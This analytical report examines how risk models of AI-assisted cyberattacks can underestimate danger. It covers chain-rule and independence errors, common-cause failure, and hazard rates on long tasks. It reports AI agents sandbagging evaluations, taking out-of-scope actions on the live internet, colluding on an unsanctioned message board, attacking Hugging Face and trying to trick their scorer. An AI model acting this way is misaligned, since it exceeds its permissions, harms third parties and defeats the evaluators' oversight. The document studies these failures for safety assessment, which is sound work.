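The estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for phishing by hobbyists. The totals were considerably higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios. AI helped most with the tactics Execution, Impact and Initial Access.

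The estimated damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder these attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline data, which lowered the averages. Attackers can stop using a tool that slows them down, so these falls probably reflect how the simulated experts made their estimates more than any effect of AI.

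Both the human and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario for small companies, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. On quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts were sometimes 70% lower. Each total multiplies three such quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In the actual results, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

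Murray and colleagues say that the results are not forecasts and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. That is reasonable if the estimates being compared have errors of about the same size, but the simulated experts' errors evidently varied between types of estimate.

### Conditioning on the previous stage alone

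The experts estimated each tactic on the condition that the previous one had succeeded. For four tactics, the product is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 2) × P(4 | 3),

whereas the chain rule conditions the third tactic on the first two and the fourth on the first three. Murray and colleagues argue that the two products are equal because every tactic is necessary, so an attack that fails at any one of them fails altogether.

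The shortened product, which conditions each step only on the one before it, can be wrong even when every step is necessary. Suppose a plan needs heads on one fair coin (step 1), heads on a second (step 2), and different faces on the two coins (step 3). The plan can never succeed, because two heads are the same face. But P(1), P(2 | 1) and P(3 | 2) are each 1/2, so the shortened product gives 1/8 instead of 0.

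The shortened product is exact if each stage can succeed only when all the earlier stages have succeeded. P(4 | 3) is then the same as P(4 | 1, 2 and 3), because success at stage 3 implies success at stages 1 and 2. If stage 3 can succeed without stage 1, the analyst must also assume that, once stage 3 has succeeded, earlier events don't affect the probability of stage 4. This assumption is known as the Markov property.

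For example, take an attack with three stages: Initial Access, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. To estimate the probability of Lateral Movement given Privilege Escalation, an expert might look at 100 past cases in which Privilege Escalation succeeded. Suppose 40 of these cases involved employees who were already inside and never needed Initial Access, and 90% of those cases went on to Lateral Movement. Of the 60 cases involving outsiders, 40% reached Lateral Movement. The overall rate is 60%, but the right figure for an attack that starts outside is 40%. Using 60% would overstate the probability of the attack by half.

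SaferAI's definitions make it hard to be sure that each stage implies the earlier ones. The product doesn't have to list the tactics in the order an attacker carries them out, and one estimate can cover several uses of a tactic at different points in the attack. The chain rule works in any order, but in an arbitrary order, success at the third tactic on the list need not imply success at the first.

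The experts may have conditioned their estimates on more than the formula specifies. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues describe the estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", and an expert who pictures an attack at the Lateral Movement stage will naturally assume that the attacker got in. An easy way to remove the ambiguity would be to ask for the probability that each tactic succeeds given that every tactic before it in the product has succeeded. Even then, the expert has to remember that attacks that get that far tend to involve unusually weak targets and capable attackers, so the remaining stages are likely to be easier than they would be for an average attack.

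### How much correlation the benchmark score absorbs

Murray and colleagues also argue that conditioning every step on a benchmark score helps to account for correlation between steps. This is true of one kind of correlation, the kind that comes from not knowing how capable the attacker's AI is. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to have a weak AI, which succeeds at each of two steps 20% of the time, or a strong one, which succeeds at each 80% of the time. Averaged over both AIs, each step has a 50% probability, and the product is 25%. If the steps are independent for each AI, the true probability of completing both is the average of 4% and 64%, or 34%. An analyst who knows which AI the attacker has can avoid this error by using that AI's probabilities.

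But if the analyst is assessing one AI system with a known score, the score is the same in every attack, so it can't explain why some attacks go well at every stage and others go badly at every stage. That depends on factors such as how well the target maintains its network and how skilled the attacker is. The scenarios reduce this variation by specifying a type of attacker and a type of target. Still, small companies in data-rich industries differ a great deal in their security, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures those differences.

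A score may also understate what an AI can do, either because testers fail to bring out its full ability or because the AI underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Every probability based on the score would then be too low at once. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if they added it to the network. Conditioning on the score does not correct this error because the score itself is wrong.

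The same paper describes two remedies for correlation. The analyst can add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, to the network and give each step a different probability for each level of skill. If nobody can name the shared cause, the analyst can use a copula, a mathematical function that correlates the steps to a chosen degree without changing the overall probability of any one step. For simplicity, the team used neither remedy in the cyber models. Both require more numbers, which would again have to come from experts.

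Correlation also affects the factors outside the chain. A higher chance of success should attract more attackers, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, but their model doesn't link the two. Suppose an analyst thinks the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and the number of attempts a year is equally likely to be 100 or 300. If the two are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is 2% of 200, or four a year. If the high success rate always goes with the high number of attempts, the expected number is the average of one (1% of 100) and nine (3% of 300), or five a year.

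### Steps with more than one way to succeed

An attacker can often carry out a tactic using several techniques, and SaferAI's models combine these in three ways. An AND step succeeds only if every technique succeeds. An OR step succeeds if at least one technique does, and the attacker can try them all. In a CHOICE step, the attacker can try only one technique, for instance because a failed attempt would reveal the attack, and the step succeeds if that technique does.

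For an OR step with two techniques, the models use

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

The last term is the probability that both techniques work only if the techniques are independent. Two ways of deceiving staff, for example, will probably both fail at a company that trains its staff well. The table shows how much dependence can matter for two techniques that each succeed against 30% of targets.

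| Type of step | Independent techniques | Both work on the same targets | No target is open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both must succeed | 9% | 30% | 0% |
| OR: one success is enough | 51% | 30% | 60% |

If techniques tend to work on the same targets, assuming independence makes an AND step look too hard and an OR step look too easy. These errors push the total in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. For an OR step with two techniques, the estimate is at most double the true probability, because it can't exceed twice the probability of the better technique, and the true probability is at least that of the better technique. The error in an AND step has no such limit. If two techniques each succeed against 1 in 100 targets, their product is 1 in 10,000, but the true probability that both succeed could be as high as 1 in 100.

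Murray and colleagues also apply the OR formula to whole alternative routes, but when routes have a stage in common, they correctly calculate that stage only once. Suppose two routes each have a 50% chance of reaching the same final stage, which succeeds 20% of the time. Treating them as two separate attacks with a 10% chance each gives a combined probability of 19%. If the final stage has the same outcome whichever route reaches it, the correct figure is the 75% chance that at least one route gets there multiplied by 20%, or 15%.

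Analysts who build Bayesian networks normally add a "leak" term to an OR step, a small probability that the step succeeds by some means not in the diagram. The team set this term to zero for simplicity, but they don't claim to have listed every route. The same omission made milestone estimates too low on tasks where agents found their own way to the answer.

### Explicit assumptions and expert judgement

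The main argument for such models is that they show experts where they disagree. Two people who call a risk "significant" may have very different figures in mind. If one gives Lateral Movement a 10% chance and the other 60%, they know what to discuss. Numerical predictions can also be tested. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures showed no change, someone would have to re-examine the model. Because the factors multiply, the team can also use logarithms to divide an increase among its causes. If AI quadruples the number of attempts and doubles the chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks rises eightfold, and the additional attempts account for two thirds of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

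There is some evidence that expert review catches mistakes. The team sent one reviewer twelve probabilities for an attack without AI, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind those three. The reviewer objected to all three. However, the test involved only one person and used historical estimates, which are easier to judge than the effects of future AI.

The main objection is that the probability of a tactic given a benchmark score is expert opinion. The scores are real test results, but Murray and colleagues agree that no objective data exist to check the probabilities assigned to them. The problem is especially clear in the phishing scenario. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, and a language model produced the estimates, yet this scenario showed the largest relative increase with the AI of 2025.

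Dividing the attack into stages may even introduce errors. Experts generally find a narrow question easier to answer, but they may imagine different methods for different stages. One might assume that the attacker enters quietly, while another estimates the next stage for an attacker who enters noisily. The method paper warns that the combined numbers may then not describe any coherent attack. In terms of the chain rule, the experts have conditioned on different histories. An analyst could check for this by also asking the experts for the probability of the whole attack and comparing it with the products of their stage estimates, though a mismatch would not show which figure was wrong.

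Wisakanto and colleagues propose a less detailed calculation in their adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, the older engineering approach to which event trees belong. As Murray and colleagues report it, the formula is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

With three factors, the assessor has fewer dependencies to overlook, and the formula includes the conditions. The assessor also has to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. However, the result is less precise. If each factor is between 1% and 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

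Neither approach has yet had a strong test against real events. Jackson and colleagues broadly support SaferAI's work, but think that experts' agreement with a model will not be enough to validate it. Among other checks, they suggest giving a network the data available before a known cyberattack and seeing whether it predicts the attack. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. Such experiments could replace some of the experts' guesses with measured rates. To measure the conditional probabilities needed for the multiplication, they would have to start each stage from the point reached by attackers who had succeeded at the earlier stages.

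## How a shared cause makes steps occur together

A common cause is a single factor that raises the probability of several steps together. For example, a badly maintained network makes every stage of a cyberattack easier. When the steps are an AI agent's own choices, the most worrying common cause is a goal. An agent that can reach its goal only by breaking its instructions might take every step in a chain for that one reason, and testing each step separately could fail to reveal this.

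### A goal in one run out of a hundred

Suppose a model has a harmful goal in 1% of its runs. In those runs it takes each of four steps with probability 0.9, and in the other 99% it takes none of them. Each step then has a marginal rate of 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. The product of the four marginal rates is

0.009⁴ ≈ 0.0000000066,

or about 7 in a billion. But the true probability of all four steps is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.66%, which is one run in about 150. The product is too low by a factor of a million.

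The size of the error depends on how rare the goal is and on the number of steps. Let g be the fraction of runs with the goal, a the probability of each step in those runs, and k the number of steps. The true probability is g × aᵏ and the product is (g × a)ᵏ, so the true probability is 1/gᵏ⁻¹ times the product. In the example, this factor is 100³, because the product includes g four times although the goal has to arise only once. If half of all runs had the goal, the factor would be only eight.

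The chain rule still gives the right answer here. The conditional probabilities are 0.9% for the first step and 90% for each of the others, which multiply to 0.66%. But the 90% is hard to measure. If the evaluator starts each later step from a state that a person wrote, every test is a fresh run, and only one fresh run in a hundred has the goal. The measured rate for steps 2, 3 and 4 is then 0.9% instead of 90%. More runs would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

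Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simplified version with two milestones. A hidden variable, fixed for the whole attempt at the task, is "on" with probability r. The agent passes every milestone if the variable is on and none if it is off. Tests that start from freshly prepared states give a pass rate of r at each milestone, so the product is r², but the agent completes the task with probability r. They require the measured rate to be at least as high as the real one after every possible history. This rules the case out, because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

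Starting the later steps from the agent's own transcripts can solve this problem. The same model runs every time, so whether a run has the goal must depend on the task, the surroundings or the text that the model has already read and written. A full copy of the transcript preserves that text, but the goal could be lost if the copy omits the model's private reasoning.

A goal that appears in 1% of runs is also fairly easy to find, though rarer goals are much harder. If the evaluator lets 1,000 runs continue in a test environment, the AI will take the first step in about nine of them and all four steps in six or seven.

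### How far the true probability can be from the product

Marginal rates don't determine the joint probability, but they do limit it. Every run that contains all the steps also contains the rarest one, so the joint probability can't exceed the rate of the rarest step. There is also a lower limit. If four steps each fail to occur in 10% of runs, then at most 40% of runs are missing a step, and at least 60% contain all four. In general,

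p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1) ≤ P(all k steps) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₖ,

with zero as the lower limit whenever the left-hand side is negative.

| Rate of each of four steps | Lowest possible joint probability | If independent | Highest possible joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 96.1% | 99% |
| 90% | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 6.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.9% | 0 | 7 in a billion | 0.9% |

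Dependence hardly matters for steps that nearly always occur, so someone who multiplies the reliabilities of good components can often ignore it. But for rare steps, dependence can matter more than everything else in the calculation. In the example, the goal produces a joint probability of 0.66%, close to the maximum of 0.9%.

The upper limit that a record of failures places on the probability of success also depends heavily on whether the milestones are assumed to be independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reuse the results of a model that failed all forty of its runs in the original milestone study, ten at each of four milestones. If the milestones are independent, these failures imply, at 97.5% confidence, that the model's probability of completing the whole task is at most about 1 in 17,000.

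Now suppose the milestones can depend on one another in any way, and let q be the probability of completing all four. The pass rate at each milestone is at least q, so each of the forty tests had at least a probability q of success, and the chance of forty failures is at most (1 − q)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives an upper limit on q of about 8.8%, more than a thousand times higher than before. Forty failed runs of the whole task would give the same limit.

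Bishop and Povyakalo proved a general version for software components in 2020. As Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues explain it, if a system fails only when every component fails, and the failures may depend on one another in any way, testing the components gives no better limit than testing the whole system. An AI task with milestones has the same structure, because the AI succeeds only if it passes every milestone. So when testing milestones gives a much lower limit than testing whole runs would, the entire improvement comes from the evaluator's assumptions about dependence.

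### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Reactor engineers met this problem because they rely on backups. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But the same technician may have serviced both pumps badly. Čepin, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines common-cause failures as two or more component faults that exist at the same time and are caused directly by a shared root cause. He notes that this dependence makes all the components more likely to fail together than the product of their individual failure probabilities suggests. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling these failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

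A shared cause also needs a way to reach more than one component. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), which studies software in digital control systems, defines a common-cause failure as one with both a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism". For the pumps, the cause is the technician's mistake and the coupling mechanism is the shared maintenance schedule. Giving the pumps to different technicians would break the coupling even if the technicians made just as many mistakes.

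Engineers include the dependencies they understand, such as a shared control system, in the event trees and fault trees. For practical purposes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves the term "common-cause failure" for potentially significant dependencies whose mechanisms the trees leave out. Analysts still need a way to quantify these.

The simplest is the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains that the analyst attributes a fraction β of each component's failure rate to a common cause and the remaining 1 − β to random failure. If each of k components fails with a small probability p, and the common cause disables all of them at once, then

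P(all k fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ.

For the two pumps, a β of 10% gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which a third pump wouldn't change, so adding one would barely help.

The same model can describe an AI agent that usually takes each step in a chain for unrelated, harmless reasons, such as misreading an instruction, but occasionally takes the steps because of a goal. In the table, each of four steps has a marginal rate of 1%, and β is the share of that rate due to the goal.

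| β | Step 1 | Step 2 after step 1 | Step 3 after steps 1 and 2 | Step 4 after steps 1 to 3 | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% | 2% | 51% | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 51% | 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 11% | 93% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

The conditional probabilities rise along the chain because each step is further evidence that the run has the goal. When β is 1%, a run that has taken step 1 has only a 1% chance of having the goal, because harmless mistakes are much more common. Two harmless mistakes in one run are rare, so the chance rises to about 50% after step 2 and to nearly 100% after step 3.

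This makes weak dependence hard to detect. An evaluator who compared the first two steps in the 0.01% row would see 1.01% instead of 1%, a difference too small for any realistic number of runs to establish. Yet that goal makes the full chain a hundred times more likely than the product. To see the jump at step 4, the evaluator would need runs that took the first three steps unaided, which only about two in a million do.

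Nuclear regulators apply the same reasoning to defective components. When analysts at the NRC learn that a component is defective, they raise its failure probability and also adjust the probability of a common-cause failure among the redundant components that the same defect could have affected. They have found that this second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the added risk. An evaluator who saw an agent deliberately take step 1 could likewise raise the estimates for steps 2 to 4 before running another test.

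Evaluators lack a good way to choose β. Plant operators can count from past records how many component failures occurred together, but there are few records of AI agents taking several steps of a dangerous chain, and developers soon replace the models involved. The beta-factor model is also crude, because it assumes that a common cause always affects every component. Čepin describes alternatives, such as the alpha-factor method, that can handle causes affecting only some components, but they need even more data.

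### The argument from goals

The beta-factor model doesn't say why an agent's steps would share a cause. The case for expecting one in agents that pursue goals has three premises:

1. The agent has a goal that calls for breaking its instructions in some runs and not in others.
2. Each step of the chain serves that goal, so the agent is more likely to take the step when it has the goal.
3. The goal lasts from the first step to the last.

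An agent that has taken the first step is therefore more likely than usual to have the goal that motivates all the steps, and so more likely to take the remaining ones.

For two steps, the premises correspond to parts of a formula. Suppose the agent takes step 1 with probability a₁ when it has the goal and b₁ when it doesn't, and step 2 with probabilities a₂ and b₂. If nothing else connects the steps, and the goal lasts, then

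P(1 and 2) − P(1) × P(2) = g(1 − g) × (a₁ − b₁) × (a₂ − b₂).

The factor g(1 − g) represents the first premise. It is zero if the goal is never present or always present. An agent that pursues the same harmful goal in every run is extremely dangerous, but its steps may be independent. In that case, if the agent behaved the same way in tests, testing each step separately would give high rates, and their product would be correct. Multiplication fails badly when the goal is rare and varies from run to run.

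The two brackets represent the second premise, and both must be positive for the argument to work. The set-up implicitly assumes the third premise by using a single value of the goal for both steps. Each premise can fail, so we should check how much of the million-fold error remains when one does.

Multiplying the steps' marginal rates can greatly underestimate the risk even when the agent's goal is unstable. An agent might break a rule at step 1 on a passing impulse, perhaps because of an odd turn in its reasoning, and return to its assigned work by step 2. Suppose the impulse has a 50% chance of lasting from each step to the next, and new impulses arise just often enough to keep every step's marginal rate at 0.9%. The probability of all four steps falls from 0.66% to 0.08%, which is still 125,000 times the product of the marginal rates. If the chance of lasting is only 10%, the probability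 is still 1,000 times the product. The error disappears only if having the impulse at one step makes it no more likely at the next.

An agent may also meet an obstacle beyond its ability. Wanting to get through a locked door does not make anyone better at picking locks, so the argument applies mainly to steps that depend on willingness rather than skill. Suppose step 3 requires skill, and the agent succeeds at it once in 1,000 tries. The true probability of the chain drops to about 7 in a million. If the evaluator measured step 3 by ordering the agent to try, and used marginal rates for the other three steps, the product would be about 7 in 10 billion. The obstacle makes the catastrophe about 900 times less likely, but the estimate is still 10,000 times too low because the other steps share a cause. If the agent could never pass the obstacle, the true probability would be zero for that route,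 but an agent with a lasting goal has a reason to look for another one.

The argument gives the wrong answer for an agent whose goal is satisfied early. Suppose an agent maintaining a server breaks its instructions to find a password it needs for its assigned job. It looks for access, obtains it, finishes the job and stops. The first three steps are strongly correlated, but the goal gives the agent no reason to do irreversible harm, and may give it a reason to avoid harm that would interfere with the job. The last bracket in the corresponding formula is then zero or negative. If irreversible harm happens only by accident in other runs, the product of the marginal rates is too high.

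The argument is therefore strongest for steps that depend on the agent's willingness and come before it has what it wants. Whether the catastrophe is one of those steps depends on the agent's goal, and an evaluator who has seen only the early steps usually can't tell.

### Clustered actions in AISI's tests

Success rates on long tasks give indirect evidence about dependence between steps in ordinary work, but until recently there were few records of agents taking several unsanctioned actions in a row. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the exercise and directed at real people or organisations.

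If the 19 actions had fallen on the 122 runs at random, the expected number of runs with at least one would be

122 × (1 − (121/122)¹⁹) ≈ 17.7.

The actual number was 10, so the actions were concentrated in fewer runs than expected by chance. Part of this comes from pooling different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 35 runs and 2 actions, both in the same run. The other five models had 44 runs and no such actions. When one model has a higher rate than the others, more of the actions occur in its runs, even if each action is independent of the rest.

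It is possible to remove that effect by looking at one model at a time.

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with an action, expected by chance | Runs with an action, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 14.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All, by model | 122 | 19 | 16.1 | 10 |

Differences between models explain only about 1.5 of the gap of nearly 8 runs. For Mythos 5 alone, 17 actions spread at random would fall into nine or fewer runs about once in 3,000 times, so luck is a poor explanation for the clustering within that model's runs.

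The clustering doesn't prove that a goal was the cause, since some of it comes from how AISI counted. AISI says that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and that most arose from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Counting that whole line as one action would give much less clustering. But the finer count is useful for estimating the probability of a chain of steps, because the question is whether an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action goes on to take others.

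AISI says the agent acted to complete its assigned task and pursued it persistently, which fits the argument from goals. It also mentions two other influences that could connect the actions. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, though some agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed. Later agents also found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

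AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. These conditions probably raised the number of actions, but they applied to every run, so they can't by themselves explain why some runs had several actions and most had none.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In a larger incident earlier that month, some agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them all isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

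OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents, but if there were 20,000, then 6% of them used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. If the two steps were independent, about 42 agents would have done both, but about 700 did. An analyst who had only the two overall rates and assumed independence would have underestimated this number by a factor of about 17. The dependence has a simple explanation in this case, because the agents learned about the attack from the board.

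Among the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough to the others. Independent decisions would not normally produce such a sudden change.

In the engineers' terms, the shared cause was an objective and the coupling mechanism was the board. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues say these agents shared the aim of tricking the program that scored their work. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI likewise describes the models' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, so they would have tended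 to respond to the same message in the same way.

This is good evidence for the second premise of the argument from goals. To get a passing score, agents took several quite different unsanctioned steps, including an attack they recognised as out of scope. Their aim was not harmful in itself, so an evaluator who looked only for malicious goals would have missed this common cause.

The incident also shows how such a goal can fail to lead to further steps. One of the main coordinating agents sought a way to alter its own task through Hugging Face's systems. It seemed to abandon the attack when other agents found no connection between those systems and its task, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

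Impossible tasks alone would cause an error much smaller than a million-fold. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. If the share were 35%, and a four-step chain could occur only on those tasks but its steps were otherwise independent, the product of the marginal rates would be too low by a factor of about 23. An evaluator can correct this error by calculating the rates separately for possible and impossible tasks, but it is harder to correct for a cause that nobody has thought to record.

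Dependence between agents has a different effect from dependence between steps. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of joining an attack. On average, one agent will join whether or not they act independently. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one joins and almost no chance that most of them do. If they all respond to the same message, there is a 1% chance that all 100 join and a 99% chance that none does. The shared cause makes incidents rarer but far larger, and a developer that has gone a long time without one could easily conclude that its agents are safe.

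The investigators can't tell from their data how strongly each of these influences mattered. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected because the agents had used the board, and they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. In a controlled test, an evaluator could give the same model possible and impossible versions of a task, with and without a way to communicate, and record how often each later step follows the earlier ones. If the later steps became common only on impossible tasks, the evaluator would know that the impossible tasks were the cause to remove. If the later steps were still common on possible tasks without communication, the cause would more likely lie in the model.

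## What long-task results show about dependence between steps

Records of agents taking several harmful steps in a row are rare, but evaluators have tens of thousands of runs in which agents attempted long, ordinary tasks. These tasks are also chains of steps that must all succeed, such as finding a fault in a program, repairing it and testing the repair. Agents can do such tasks safely in a test, so researchers can compare the success rate on whole tasks with the rate they would expect if the steps were independent.

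### A constant hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. If the steps of a task are independent and equally hard, the hazard rate stays the same from start to finish. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this is roughly true of AI agents. He measured the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, so his unit is one minute of human work. With a constant hazard rate λ per minute, the probability of completing a task of t minutes is

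S(t) = e^(−λt) = (1/2)^(t/h),

where h = (ln 2)/λ. As with a radioactive atom, h is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

A single number fixes the whole curve, which makes the model easy to check. The length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time should be

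h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h,

or about a third of the half-life. (Three periods with an 80% success rate give 0.8³, which is close to a half.) The length for 99% success should be about 1/70 of the half-life.

Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a second and 30 hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each agent's success rate against the logarithm of the time the tasks take people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

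Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's analysis, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard rate predicts a ratio of 3.1 between the two, and Ord considered the difference between that and the actual ratio of 4 to be within the error. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the ratios were generally above 3.1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that later model's horizons on the same set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. With a constant hazard rate, a model with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would have a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes.

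The success rate therefore falls more slowly with length than independent, equally hard steps would imply. Human results show the same pattern more strongly. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would leave 0.4% at 12 hours, because that is eight half-lives. (Ord puts it at 6.25%, but he halves the rate at each doubling of length instead of every hour and a half.)

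### The Weibull fits

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients last. Its formula is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The number s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as t increases if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The 50% horizon is 3.1^(1/κ) times the 80% horizon, so a κ of 0.6 gives a ratio of 6.6.

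Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to drop his earlier view, and he now thought that an agent's hazard rate falls as it works through a task. He was still puzzled that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was close to those of other agents, because he had expected the wide gap between its two horizons to give it a low, human-like κ.

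The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models, but they differ for very short and very long tasks. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. Tasks far longer than the agent usually manages matter more for catastrophic risk. For a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate gives a success rate of 0.1%, a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 gives 6%, and a curve of METR's type with the same two horizons gives 16%. So even in ordinary work, multiplying as though steps were independent could make the answer about a hundred times too low.

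### What repeated runs add

A curve that falls slowly has two possible explanations. Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, perhaps because they have come to understand it. Or the tasks may differ in difficulty, so that the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. In that case, difficulty is a common cause that affects all of a task's steps. Ord raised this second possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Hamilton later noted that length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data.

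*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of success against task length can separate the two, however much data it uses. The made-up example below shows why. Half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard rate is constant within every task.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | One run succeeds, all tasks | Two runs of the same task both succeed |
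|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 93% | 72% | 56% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 87% | 56% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 76% | 41% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 57% | 29% | 16% |

If every task had the same constant hazard rate, the 41% success rate at four hours would imply 17% at eight hours, but the actual rate is 29%. Someone who saw only the fourth column would conclude that the hazard rate falls during a task, but the example is constructed so that it doesn't.

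The last column solves the problem, because each entry equals the one-run success rate in the row below. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. On one task with a constant hazard rate λ, a run succeeds with probability e^(−λt). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the probability that one run succeeds at a task twice as long.
2. This holds for every value of λ, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard tasks.
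3. If the hazard rate is constant within tasks, the two-run success rate at any length must therefore equal the one-run success rate at double that length, however much the tasks differ.
4. If the hazard rate falls within tasks, a task twice as long carries less than twice the total hazard. The matching length is then more than double. If the hazard rate rises within tasks, the matching length is less than double.

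If success within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, the matching length is 2^(1/k) times the original, or four times if k is 0.5 and 1.4 times if k is 2. The curve across tasks shows only that k is at least as large as the κ fitted to it, so a κ of 0.6 allows a hazard rate within each task that falls, stays constant or rises. When Zhao simulated a constant hazard rate on tasks of varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, which looks like a steeper fall in the hazard rate than Hamilton found for the best models.

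Zhao then applied the test to METR's repeated runs on its original 170 tasks and on a later, enlarged set of 228, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate on either set. On the original set, the five most capable models all had a matching length clearly below double. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was about 1.35 times the original length, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 1.7. These estimates use pairs of runs launched at different times, because a shared technical fault might make runs launched together succeed or fail together.

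The later set gives weaker support. Only five of its ten most capable models had enough runs launched at different times, and the interval was entirely below double for three of those five. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people rather than estimated, none of the ten intervals was entirely below double.

Another analysis of the same data, by Merlet Echavarría, supports the same conclusion. Zhao cites its finding that the 50% horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs is about 2.4 times shorter than for one run. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter. Agents evidently tend to succeed at a given task every time or never. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that every run had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% predicted if the runs were independent.

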